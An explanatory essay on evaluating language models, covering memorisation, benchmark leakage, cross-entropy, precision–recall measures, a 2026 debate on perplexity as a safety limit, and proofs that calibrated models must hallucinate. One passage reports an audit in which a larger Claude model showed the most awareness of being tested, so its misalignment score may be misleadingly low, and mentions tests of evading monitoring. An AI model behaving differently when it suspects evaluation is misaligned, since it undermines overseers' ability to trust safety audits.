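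A modern language model couldn't be a pure copier because it lacks the room to store all its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. To fit, the text would have to be compressed nearly two thousand times, which is far more than is possible.

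Models trained on real text memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. As the training set grew further, they memorised less of it and relied more on general patterns. The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were several times too low. Real models copy some texts almost completely but most texts hardly at all.

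### Test questions in the training data

Copying distorts error rates most when the training data contain the test itself. A model can then get the questions right by recalling the answers, and its low error rate is accurate only for questions it has already seen.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leaks of test questions in four base models on 20 tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the complete question and the reference answer, and neither was in the prompt.

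ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions. In one problem it preserved a misspelling, "examble". Its average score over the 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, from 78.0 to 76.5.

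The adjusted score is not an estimate of how well ERNIE would do on new questions. It may be too low because the model could probably have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. On HumanEval its score drops from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates its ability to program. The score could also be too high because the strict matching rule misses reworded questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes a similar problem with cleaning training data, where deleting the exact questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions that still point to the answer.

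Testing a model on new questions gives a better measure. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on any number of copies did no better than models that had never seen the test. The models had learned the answers without learning how to solve the problems. These models had at most 344 million parameters, and a larger one might learn something more general from the same copies.

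### A copier that answers questions

Recalling a stored answer defeats the purpose of a mathematics test, but recall is the only way to know a birthday. A lookup table makes proper use of the copier's 80 birthdays by storing each question with its answer, giving the answer when someone asks that question, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

In the 100-question quiz, the lookup table answers 80 questions correctly and declines 20.

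| | Correct answer | "I don't know" | True, but about another person | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0.9% | 12.2% | 86.9% | 0 |
| Lookup table | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted model, always answering | 80% | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The first three models state no falsehoods, so each has an error rate of zero. Anyone who wanted to know a birthday would choose the lookup table, so an error rate of zero doesn't by itself indicate a defect. No model could do much better than the lookup table here, because the data don't contain the other 20 birthdays.

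Kalai and colleagues describe a database with a calculator as a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The database is a lookup table and can only repeat what it contains, but the calculator follows a rule and can therefore give correct answers that nobody stored. The same few lines of code can add any of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 999, while each birthday needs its own entry in the database.

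Even a database built only from the training data can be useful to a language model. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model could consult one while it writes, because its limited capacity may cause it to get facts in that data wrong. The model would still produce the fluent language, using the exact facts from the database.

A plain lookup table answers only questions that match its stored wording. If it stores "What is Ada's birthday?" and someone asks "When was Ada born?", it finds no match and gives no answer. A looser matching rule would fix this, but it could also match the question to another person with a similar name and give the wrong date. A developer who wants the table to answer more questions may therefore have to accept some errors.

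The table's usefulness also depends on what people ask. It would answer every question correctly if they all concerned the 80 people in the data, but it would behave exactly like the abstainer if they all concerned the 20 who are missing. Its error rate would be zero in both cases.

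## Measuring fit to the whole distribution

A tester's choice of questions can decide how good a lookup table looks. Measures of fit remove that choice by scoring a model on new text from the true distribution, so each text counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The score depends on the probability the model gives to every real text, including texts it would never produce, and the error rate ignores those texts.

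### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The standard measure is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model q gives to text from the true distribution p:

H(p, q) = the sum of p(x) × (−ln q(x)) over all texts x.

A model's score on a text x is −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score is 0.7 nats for a probability of 1/2 and 6.9 nats for 1/1,000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so lower scores are better. Nobody knows p, the true distribution of real text, so developers average the score over held-out texts. Research on images often reports this average with its sign reversed, as the average log-likelihood.

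A language model's log loss on a text is the sum of its log losses on the tokens, and developers usually divide it by the number of tokens. This average is the cross-entropy per token, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 20 per token is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

No model can score lower than the true distribution itself, whose score is its entropy. In the birthday world, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1 and each of the 100 true birthdays has 0.009, so the entropy is

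0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 4.711 = 4.47 nats.

The fitted model gives the right probability to everything in the training data, but only 0.18/7,300 to each of the 20 absent birthdays. A text about one of those therefore costs 10.610 nats, and the model scores

0.1 × 2.303 + 0.72 × 4.711 + 0.18 × 10.610 = 5.53 nats.

The difference between the two scores, 1.06 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the fitted model from the truth:

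KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p).

In this example, the divergence is exactly 0.18 × ln 365, because in 18% of new texts the model spreads over 365 dates the probability that belongs on a single date. For real text, the entropy is unknown, so the divergence is too. But the entropy is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' cross-entropies equals the difference between their divergences.

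These scores also measure compression. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the same average, taken with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits an ideal code built on the model needs to store a text without loss. In the birthday world, a code built on the true distribution needs 6.4 bits per text, and one built on the fitted model needs 8.0.

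The abstainer gives zero probability to 90% of new texts and the copier to 18%, and a single such text in the test set makes a model's score infinite. The test set must be large enough to contain one. Among ten held-out texts, there is a 14% chance that none is new to the copier, which would then beat the fitted model by 0.2 nats per text because it reserves no probability for unseen birthdays. With 100 held-out texts, that chance is about two in a billion, so both the abstainer and the copier almost certainly score infinity.

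### Removing the infinity

A trivial defect can make a model's perplexity infinite. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never writes a Z, which has infinite perplexity however good it is at everything else. The infinite perplexity of the model that abstains may be a similar technicality.

Mixing in a little of another model removes the zeros and shows that the infinite loss was a technicality. Suppose each token has a 99% chance of coming from the model without Z and a 1% chance of coming from the ordinary model, which is identical except that it uses Z. The loss on tokens containing a Z is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than under the ordinary model, and the loss on other tokens is no higher. If one token in 500 contains a Z, the average loss is less than 0.01 nats above the ordinary model's.

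Mixing in a little of the fitted model still leaves the abstainer with a poor cross-entropy. Suppose a model behaves like the abstainer 99% of the time and like the fitted model 1% of the time. It can produce every valid text, and its error rate is 1% of the fitted model's, or about 0.18%. But it gives each true birthday only a hundredth of the probability that the fitted model does, and its cross-entropy is about 9.4 nats. That is only slightly better than the 10.5 nats of a model that has learned nothing and gives all 36,501 plausible texts equal probability.

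### Good scores with bad samples

Cross-entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. Theis and colleagues describe a model that outputs noise 99% of the time and otherwise draws from an excellent model, an argument they take from earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Let g be the excellent model and n the noise. For any text or image x,

ln[0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)] ≥ ln[0.01 g(x)] = ln g(x) − ln 100.

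The mixture's score is therefore at most 4.6 nats worse than the excellent model's, however bad the noise is. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels wide and high, models' scores can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 would go unnoticed even though 99 of every 100 images from the mixture would be noise.

Long texts behave the same way. If a model's cross-entropy is 2 nats per token, its total loss on a 1,000-token document averages 2,000 nats. A second model that wrote gibberish in 99 documents out of 100 could score within 0.005 nats per token of the first.

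Theis and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the mixture would still work well in many applications, because real input makes the noise component implausible. Suppose a user supplies ten tokens of ordinary text, and the excellent model gives each of them ten times the probability that the noise does. The evidence then favours the excellent model by ten billion to one, which far outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 in favour of noise. The mixture would continue the text with noise about once in 100 million attempts, whereas without a prompt it would produce noise 99 times in 100.

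That defence works only if the noise looks different from real text. In the birthday world, the noise could be the 36,400 false sentences, all equally likely, and the excellent model could be the true distribution. A prompt such as "Ada's birthday is" fits a false sentence as well as a true one, so the mixture would still give a wrong date about 99% of the time. Its cross-entropy would be 9.1 nats, slightly better than that of the model that abstains 99% of the time.

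Theis and colleagues also consider a mixture that is 99% copied training images. Nearly all its samples look real, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.6 nats. The drop is much smaller when the copier is mixed with the fitted model. Negative log-likelihood rises from 5.5 nats for the fitted model alone to 6.2 for the mixture, while the error rate falls from 18% to 0.18%.

| | Error rate | Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity, rounded |
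|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 | 4.5 | 87 |
| Fitted model | 18% | 5.5 | 250 |
| 99% copier, 1% fitted model | 0.18% | 6.2 | 490 |
| 99% random falsehoods, 1% true distribution | 99% | 9.1 | 8,700 |
| 99% abstainer, 1% fitted model | 0.18% | 9.4 | 12,700 |
| All plausible texts equally likely | 99.7% | 10.5 | 36,500 |

Nobody trains such mixtures on purpose, and in ordinary models good log-likelihood and good samples may go together. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better log-likelihood also produced image patches that fooled human observers more often. They point out that the patches were small and that all the models were trained to minimise KL divergence, so the link may not hold for models trained in other ways. The mixtures prove only that log-likelihood and sample quality cannot be inferred from each other.

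The copier mixture in the table does well on both numbers, but at least 99% of its output repeats training text. Detecting this requires a test for copying.

### Precision and recall

The KL divergence averages over real text, so it penalizes omissions far more than inventions. It is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something real, whereas giving probability to something false raises it only by leaving less probability for real text. Swapping the two distributions to get KL(q‖p) reverses the ranking. The copier then comes first with 0.2 nats, the abstainer scores 2.3, and the fitted model scores infinity because it gives some probability to falsehoods.

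*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) argues that a single number can't distinguish these failures. It compares two generators of handwritten digits with similar scores on FID, a popular measure for generated images. One drew convincing digits but left some out, while the other seemed to draw all ten, but badly.

They therefore use two numbers. In their simplest form, precision is the share of the model's output that could have come from the true distribution, and recall is the share of the true distribution that the model could produce:

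precision = the sum of q(x) over all x with p(x) > 0

recall = the sum of p(x) over all x with q(x) > 0

Recall in this sense is the model's breadth. In the birthday world, precision is 1 minus the error rate, because every valid text has some probability under the true distribution.

Both definitions ignore how much probability a text gets, provided that it gets some. The model that abstains 99% of the time therefore has a precision of 0.998 and a breadth of 100%, which looks almost ideal. Sajjadi and colleagues deal with this by drawing a whole curve. For each positive number λ, they calculate a precision α and a recall β:

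α(λ) = the sum over all x of the smaller of λp(x) and q(x)

β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

Precision is highest when λ is large, and recall is highest when λ is small. At λ = 1, both equal the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

| | Highest precision | Breadth (highest recall) | Precision and recall at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Copier | 1 | 82% | 82% |
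| Fitted model | 0.82 | 100% | 82% |
| 99% abstainer, 1% fitted model | 0.998 | 100% | 11% |

The last column shows that the mixture overlaps with the true distribution hardly more than the abstainer does. The copier and the fitted model both overlap with it by 82%, so this number alone doesn't show that the copier falls short by leaving things out and the fitted model by making things up.

The fitted model's breadth is 100% because it can produce even the 20 absent birthdays, but it gives each of them only 1/365 of the right probability. Its recall reaches 100% only where its precision has dropped to 0.3%. At a recall of 82%, the copier's precision is 100% and the fitted model's is 82%. Anyone who cares about precision would therefore pick the copier from these curves, even though the fitted model is far ahead on cross-entropy. The curves penalize the copier for the 18% it misses but not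 for copying.

### Estimating precision and recall from samples

Researchers cannot measure p(x) or q(x) directly for images, so they compare a set of real images with a set of generated ones. They first use a neural network trained to recognise objects to convert each image into a list of numbers, called features. Images with similar content get similar features.

Sajjadi and colleagues then group all the images into 20 clusters by similarity and compare how the real and generated images are distributed over the clusters. To check the method, they used real images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the reference set. They used other real images in place of a generator's output, starting with one class and adding the rest one at a time. Leaving out some of the five classes lowered recall, and adding a sixth or later class lowered precision. FID was about the same with four classes as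 with six, but the precision-recall curves were very different. They saw the same pattern with text.

Precision and recall computed from clusters ignore differences between sentences in the same cluster. Suppose a clustering program puts "I don't know" in one cluster and all birthday sentences, true or false, in another. The true shares are 10% and 90%, and the copier's are 12% and 88%, so the copier gets a precision and recall of about 98% at λ = 1. The fitted model matches the true shares exactly and gets 100%, although 18% of its output is false.

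Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, use nearest neighbours instead of clusters. Their method has three steps:

1. Around each real image, draw a sphere that reaches to its kth nearest neighbour among the real images. Together, the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy.
2. Do the same for the generated images.
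3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the real region, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the generated region.

As an example with k = 1, suppose the real items lie at 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a line. Each item's nearest neighbour is 1 away, so the real region runs from 0 to 6. If the generated items lie at 1.5 and 2.5, both fall inside the real region, so precision is 100%. The generated region runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and contains two of the four real items, so recall is 50%.

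If the model also generates one bad item at 9, precision correctly falls to 2/3. But the new item's nearest neighbour is 6.5 away, so its sphere stretches from 2.5 to 15.5 and includes the real items at 4 and 5. Recall rises to 100%, although the model is no better at generating items like them. *Rarity Score* (2022) describes this problem, in which an isolated generated image enlarges the region counted as covered and makes recall too high.

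A later measure, coverage, avoids the inflation by using spheres only around real items, which tend to include fewer outliers than generated items. Coverage is the share of real items whose sphere contains at least one generated item. In the example, it is 50% with or without the bad item.

Because of this inflation, a model that copies just two training images can get a perfect score. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs such a model, which outputs only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so the radius of each sphere is the distance between them, and each sphere contains every training image. Recall is 1 on the training images and very probably also on test images from the same source. Precision is 1 because both outputs are real images. In the example on a line, a model that produced only the items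 at 1 and 5 would have a precision and recall of 1.

A model that copies the entire training set can get a high recall estimate without such a trick, because its images are real and their spheres cover the spaces between them, where most new images lie. The estimate treats a new image as covered if the training data contained something similar. That is often reasonable for photographs of cats, since a new cat resembles others. It fails for birthdays, because a model that has stored Ben's birthday can't produce Ada's, even though "Ada was born on 3 May" may have features close to those of "Ben was born on 3 May". The copier's estimated recall would then be well above its true breadth of 82%.

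Precision estimated from features can also miss errors. "Ada was born on 4 May" is false, but its features are probably close to those of the true sentence, so it would count as realistic. The fitted model's estimated precision could therefore be near 1 when the exact figure is 0.82.

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, add that these estimates are insensitive to changes in the distribution. An item is either inside a region or outside it, so moving most of the output to one spot within the region leaves precision unchanged. They replace the yes-or-no decision with a probability. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that nearest-neighbour precision, coverage and Park and Kim's measure all estimate the end points of a precision–recall curve, which are the highest precision and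 the highest recall. The 99% abstainer mixture nearly maximises both, so a developer needs the middle of the curve to detect such a model.

### Versions for text

MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, adapts the idea to language models. It uses a language model to convert human and generated passages into features, then groups the features into clusters. The share of passages in each cluster gives two distributions, p for human text and q for generated text. MAUVE compares each with a blend of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q. For many values of λ, it converts KL(q‖r) and KL(p‖r) into a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The pairs form a curve, and the score is the area under it.

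The blend gives some probability to everything that either distribution can produce, so the divergences of p and q from the blend are always finite. In the birthday world, all three models therefore have finite scores that can be compared. The figures below use an even blend and the exact distributions, without clusters.

| | KL(q‖r), for inventions | KL(p‖r), for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 0.60 | 0.45 |
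| Copier | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Fitted model | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The copier comes closest to the truth on both. Clustering would help it further by hiding some of what it omits. MAUVE can detect a model that rambles or repeats itself, but like the measures for images, it doesn't penalize copying or directly check facts.

Florian Le Bronnec and colleagues applied precision and recall to language models in 2024. They found a trade-off between quality and variety, particularly in models tuned on instructions or human feedback. Developers normally tune assistants this way, and the tuning also makes likelihood less informative about them.

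### Likelihood and finished assistants

Anyone can calculate the cross-entropy of a model whose parameters are public. But companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so outsiders can't calculate its cross-entropy on real text. Cross-entropy is also hard to calculate for models that reason before they reply, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up.

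Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their per-token perplexities hard to compare. Suppose model A splits a sentence into 10 tokens and has a perplexity of 9, while model B splits it into 8 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. B predicted the sentence better despite its higher perplexity, because its total loss is 8 × ln 12 = 19.9 nats, compared with 10 × ln 9 = 22.0 for A. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by converting each model's total loss to a common number of tokens. Spread over A's 10 tokens, B's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 7.3.

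Even in a fair comparison, the model with the lower perplexity may be right less often. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right and gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9% every time. The other gets eight right and gives its chosen answer 80% every time. The less accurate model has the lower perplexity, 1.6 against 2.0, because the other model's single confident mistake adds 6.9 nats to its total loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. It also proves that if a Transformer (the usual design for language models) predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, then under certain conditions there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity.

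A deeper problem with judging an assistant by fit is that its developer deliberately changes the model so that it no longer matches ordinary text. The fitted model could become a more honest assistant if its developer moved the 18% of probability it assigns to guesses to "I don't know". It would still give all 80 birthdays correctly, and its error rate would drop from 18% to 0. But its cross-entropy would rise from 5.5 nats to infinity, or to 6.3 nats if it kept a 1% share of the original model. A developer who chose between the two by cross-entropy would therefore keep the model that makes up birthdays.

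### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a good compressor, or equivalently a good predictor, on a very large body of data (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki therefore proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits and commit not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

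Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity (cross-entropy) figures for 13 base models on held-out data from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

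Cross-entropy also barely changed over almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved a great deal. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures. He called loss (another name for cross-entropy) "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

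Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the losses in more detail.

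| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 fit text equally well but are 15.5 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 fits text better than o3 but is less capable, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to about 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

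These pairs are hand-picked, and perplexity looks more useful in a wider comparison. Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with public parameters and predicted their capability scores from the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Perplexity thus helps predict capability, but about half of the progress would continue without any change in it. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

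Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. According to 机器之心, the company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly towards a different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a higher loss does the company almost no harm. The model that never writes Z is an extreme example of a model whose loss looks much worse than its output.

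The third concerns safety. A limit on pretraining might lead companies to use smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. As preliminary evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. The score was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, and fell with each larger model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its score may be misleadingly low.

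The two companies' losses can't be compared with each other either, because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units. Faisal reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The choice of data may matter less than the units. Critics objected that OpenAI had used code, which recent models train on more heavily, but Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

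Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including a capability score, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent assessors inside the companies would check the figures, since outsiders can't measure unreleased models.

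## Why a model that fits its data must sometimes err

Of the three birthday models, the fitted model has the best cross-entropy and is the only one that errs. More careful training on the same texts would not remove its errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training distribution well must produce errors wherever it can't tell valid texts from false ones. Their proof compares writing valid texts with the easier task of recognising them.

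### Recognising valid texts

Imagine a test in which half of the texts come from the true distribution p, so they are all valid. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The test-taker labels each text "valid" or "error".

A language model can classify the texts in this test because it assigns a probability q(x) to every text x. It labels x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate m is the share of texts in the test that get the wrong label.

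Theorem 1 of the *Nature* version holds for any model q and any true distribution p that contains no errors:

q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny when errors far outnumber them. The calibration gap, δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, is the difference between how often the model produces texts in T, the set it labels valid, and how often those texts really occur. If |V|/|E| and δ are negligible, a model that mislabels 9% of the test must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

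The proof separates the texts in T from all the others, which form a set B.

1. An error in T makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Errors in T therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as they add to m.
2. The model also mislabels every valid text in B. Valid texts fill half of the test, so these mistakes add half of p(B) to m.
3. The model's own probability for B is at least p(B) − δ, because a gap of δ on T implies an equal gap on everything else.
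4. Very little of that probability can rest on valid texts. B contains at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they hold at most |V|/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, rests on errors.
5. Adding the errors in T to the errors in B gives the theorem.

A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for the valid texts it fails to recognise. Since it can't single them out, it spreads that probability over many texts, most of them false. The fitted model reserves 18% of its probability this way, and only 0.05 percentage points of that go to true birthdays.

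Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any method of density estimation. It therefore doesn't depend on word-by-word writing, which people sometimes blame for hallucination because a model may begin a sentence it can't finish truthfully.

### The theorem and the birthday models

In the birthday world, the threshold is 1/36,400, or about 0.0027%. The fitted model assigns a slightly lower probability, 0.0025%, to each of its 7,300 sentences about the absent people, so it labels them all as errors. It is wrong about the 20 that state true birthdays. These make up 18% of the valid half of the test, which gives m = 0.09.

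| | Misclassification rate (m) | Calibration gap (δ) | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstainer | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted model | 0.09 | 0 | 17.7% | 17.95% |

For the abstainer and the copier, the formula gives a number just below zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. The abstainer classes only "I don't know" as valid, and it always outputs this instead of doing so 10% of the time. The copier always produces texts from its training data, although they make up only 82% of real text.

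The copier and the fitted model have learned the same facts, so they have the same misclassification rate and differ only in their calibration gap. A model that never errs must either recognise nearly every valid text, as the true distribution does, or have a calibration gap of at least 2m − |V|/|E|. No model can recognise the 20 birthdays missing from the data except by luck, so an error-free model of this world has to be badly calibrated.

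### Why pretraining closes the gap

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, and a model with a calibration gap can always lower its cross-entropy by a simple change. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to one. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy becomes

−p(T) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × q(T)).

At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), and the calibration gap is the size of that slope. If the slope isn't zero, moving s slightly in one direction improves the fit, so the model has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that training should leave only a small gap in any class of models flexible enough to approximate this change.

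For example, the mixture of 99% copier and 1% fitted model gives T a probability of 99.8%. The true figure is 82%, so the gap is about 0.18. Scaling T's probability down to 82% turns the mixture into exactly the fitted model, which improves the fit and brings back the errors.

This argument concerns the loss on the true distribution, whereas pretraining lowers the loss on the training texts. A model with unlimited capacity could reach the lowest possible training loss by becoming the copier, whose real gap is 0.18. Modern language models lack the capacity for that, and developers check the fit on held-out text, so the argument is reasonable in practice, though it doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

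The same caution applies to measuring δ. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it. For the copier both shares are 100%, so the auditor would find no gap. With held-out texts instead of training texts, the shares would be 82% and 100%. The auditor would also need a value for |E|, which nobody knows for ordinary language.

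Evidence from a real model is indirect. OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but reinforcement learning made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala present the charts as consistent with their theory, but they note that calibration on four answer options differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

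### A perfect gap with useless output

A model with a small calibration gap can still be bad. Suppose a model gives each of the 36,501 plausible texts the same probability, 1/36,501. This is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model labels no text valid. T is then empty, q(T) and p(T) are both zero, and δ = 0. Yet the model errs 99.7% of the time. Its misclassification rate is 0.5, and the theorem correctly gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%.

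Kalai and Vempala compare such a model to a weather forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, the yearly average. The forecasts are calibrated, since it rains on that share of days, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Cross-entropy, unlike calibration, penalises this lack of information.

A model that almost always abstains can also have a moderate gap. The mixture of 99% abstainer and 1% fitted model has a δ of about 0.18, close to the copier's, because its 80 known birthdays still have just enough probability to pass the threshold. The gap compares the model with reality only at that threshold, so it doesn't depend on how the probability is distributed above it.

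### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 depends on the misclassification rate, which is hard to measure for real text. For facts without any pattern, a count of the training data can take its place. Kalai and Vempala proved the original version of this result for models that write without a prompt. They assumed that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training documents are true, and that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. With 99% confidence, their bound is

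hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/falsehoods) − 6.2/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Their miscalibration compares the model with reality at many levels of probability instead of one. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is minute for statements such as who ate what, where, when and why. For birthdays it is 1/364, and 300/364 is 0.82, so the bound is nearly always empty.

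Theorem 3 of the *Nature* version fixes this and adds prompts and abstentions. Each training example pairs a prompt, such as "When was Ada born?", with a response. The right answer to each prompt is a random choice from a set of possible answers, independent of all the others. A response is either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, now counts the prompts that the data answer exactly once, as a share of the N examples. With a probability of at least 99%, every training method then produces a model for which

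error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a prompt, taken for the prompt with the fewest. For birthdays it is 364.

If a billion examples have a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model must err at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, the third term grows to 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 7.7%. With ten thousand, the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. It is therefore useful only for very large collections, not for a sample of 180 birthday texts.

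Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the answers to absent prompts as if they were drawn at random after training, which is allowed because training never uses those answers. Suppose the trained model labels k of the 365 dates valid for some absent person. The true date is among them with probability k/365, so the model rejects it with probability 1 − k/365. On average, the model also accepts a fraction k/365 of the false dates. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever k is, so the model's labels for absent people are no more accurate than random guesses. As a result, 2m is about equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

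They also show that the bound is nearly exact. A method that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest has no calibration gap at any threshold, and with a billion examples its error rate is at most 20.0%. The fitted model works this way.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread, because the first 20% is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the ten texts about Ada and the others, three of the six people appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 3/10, not 1/2.

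The theorem also explains why putting "I don't know" in the training data doesn't stop a base model from making errors. If people say "I don't know" in 10% of the texts, the fitted model will say it 10% of the time. It has learned how often writers lack an answer, which is unrelated to which answers are missing from its training data.

Singleton rates vary widely between kinds of facts. Country capitals appear often, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not force models to make errors about them, and in practice models rarely do. A date that appears only in one obituary is a singleton. Invented references to books and articles have been a notorious kind of hallucination, but they are harder to explain this way because publications usually appear in many places, such as the writer's own web page, indexes and other people's reference lists.

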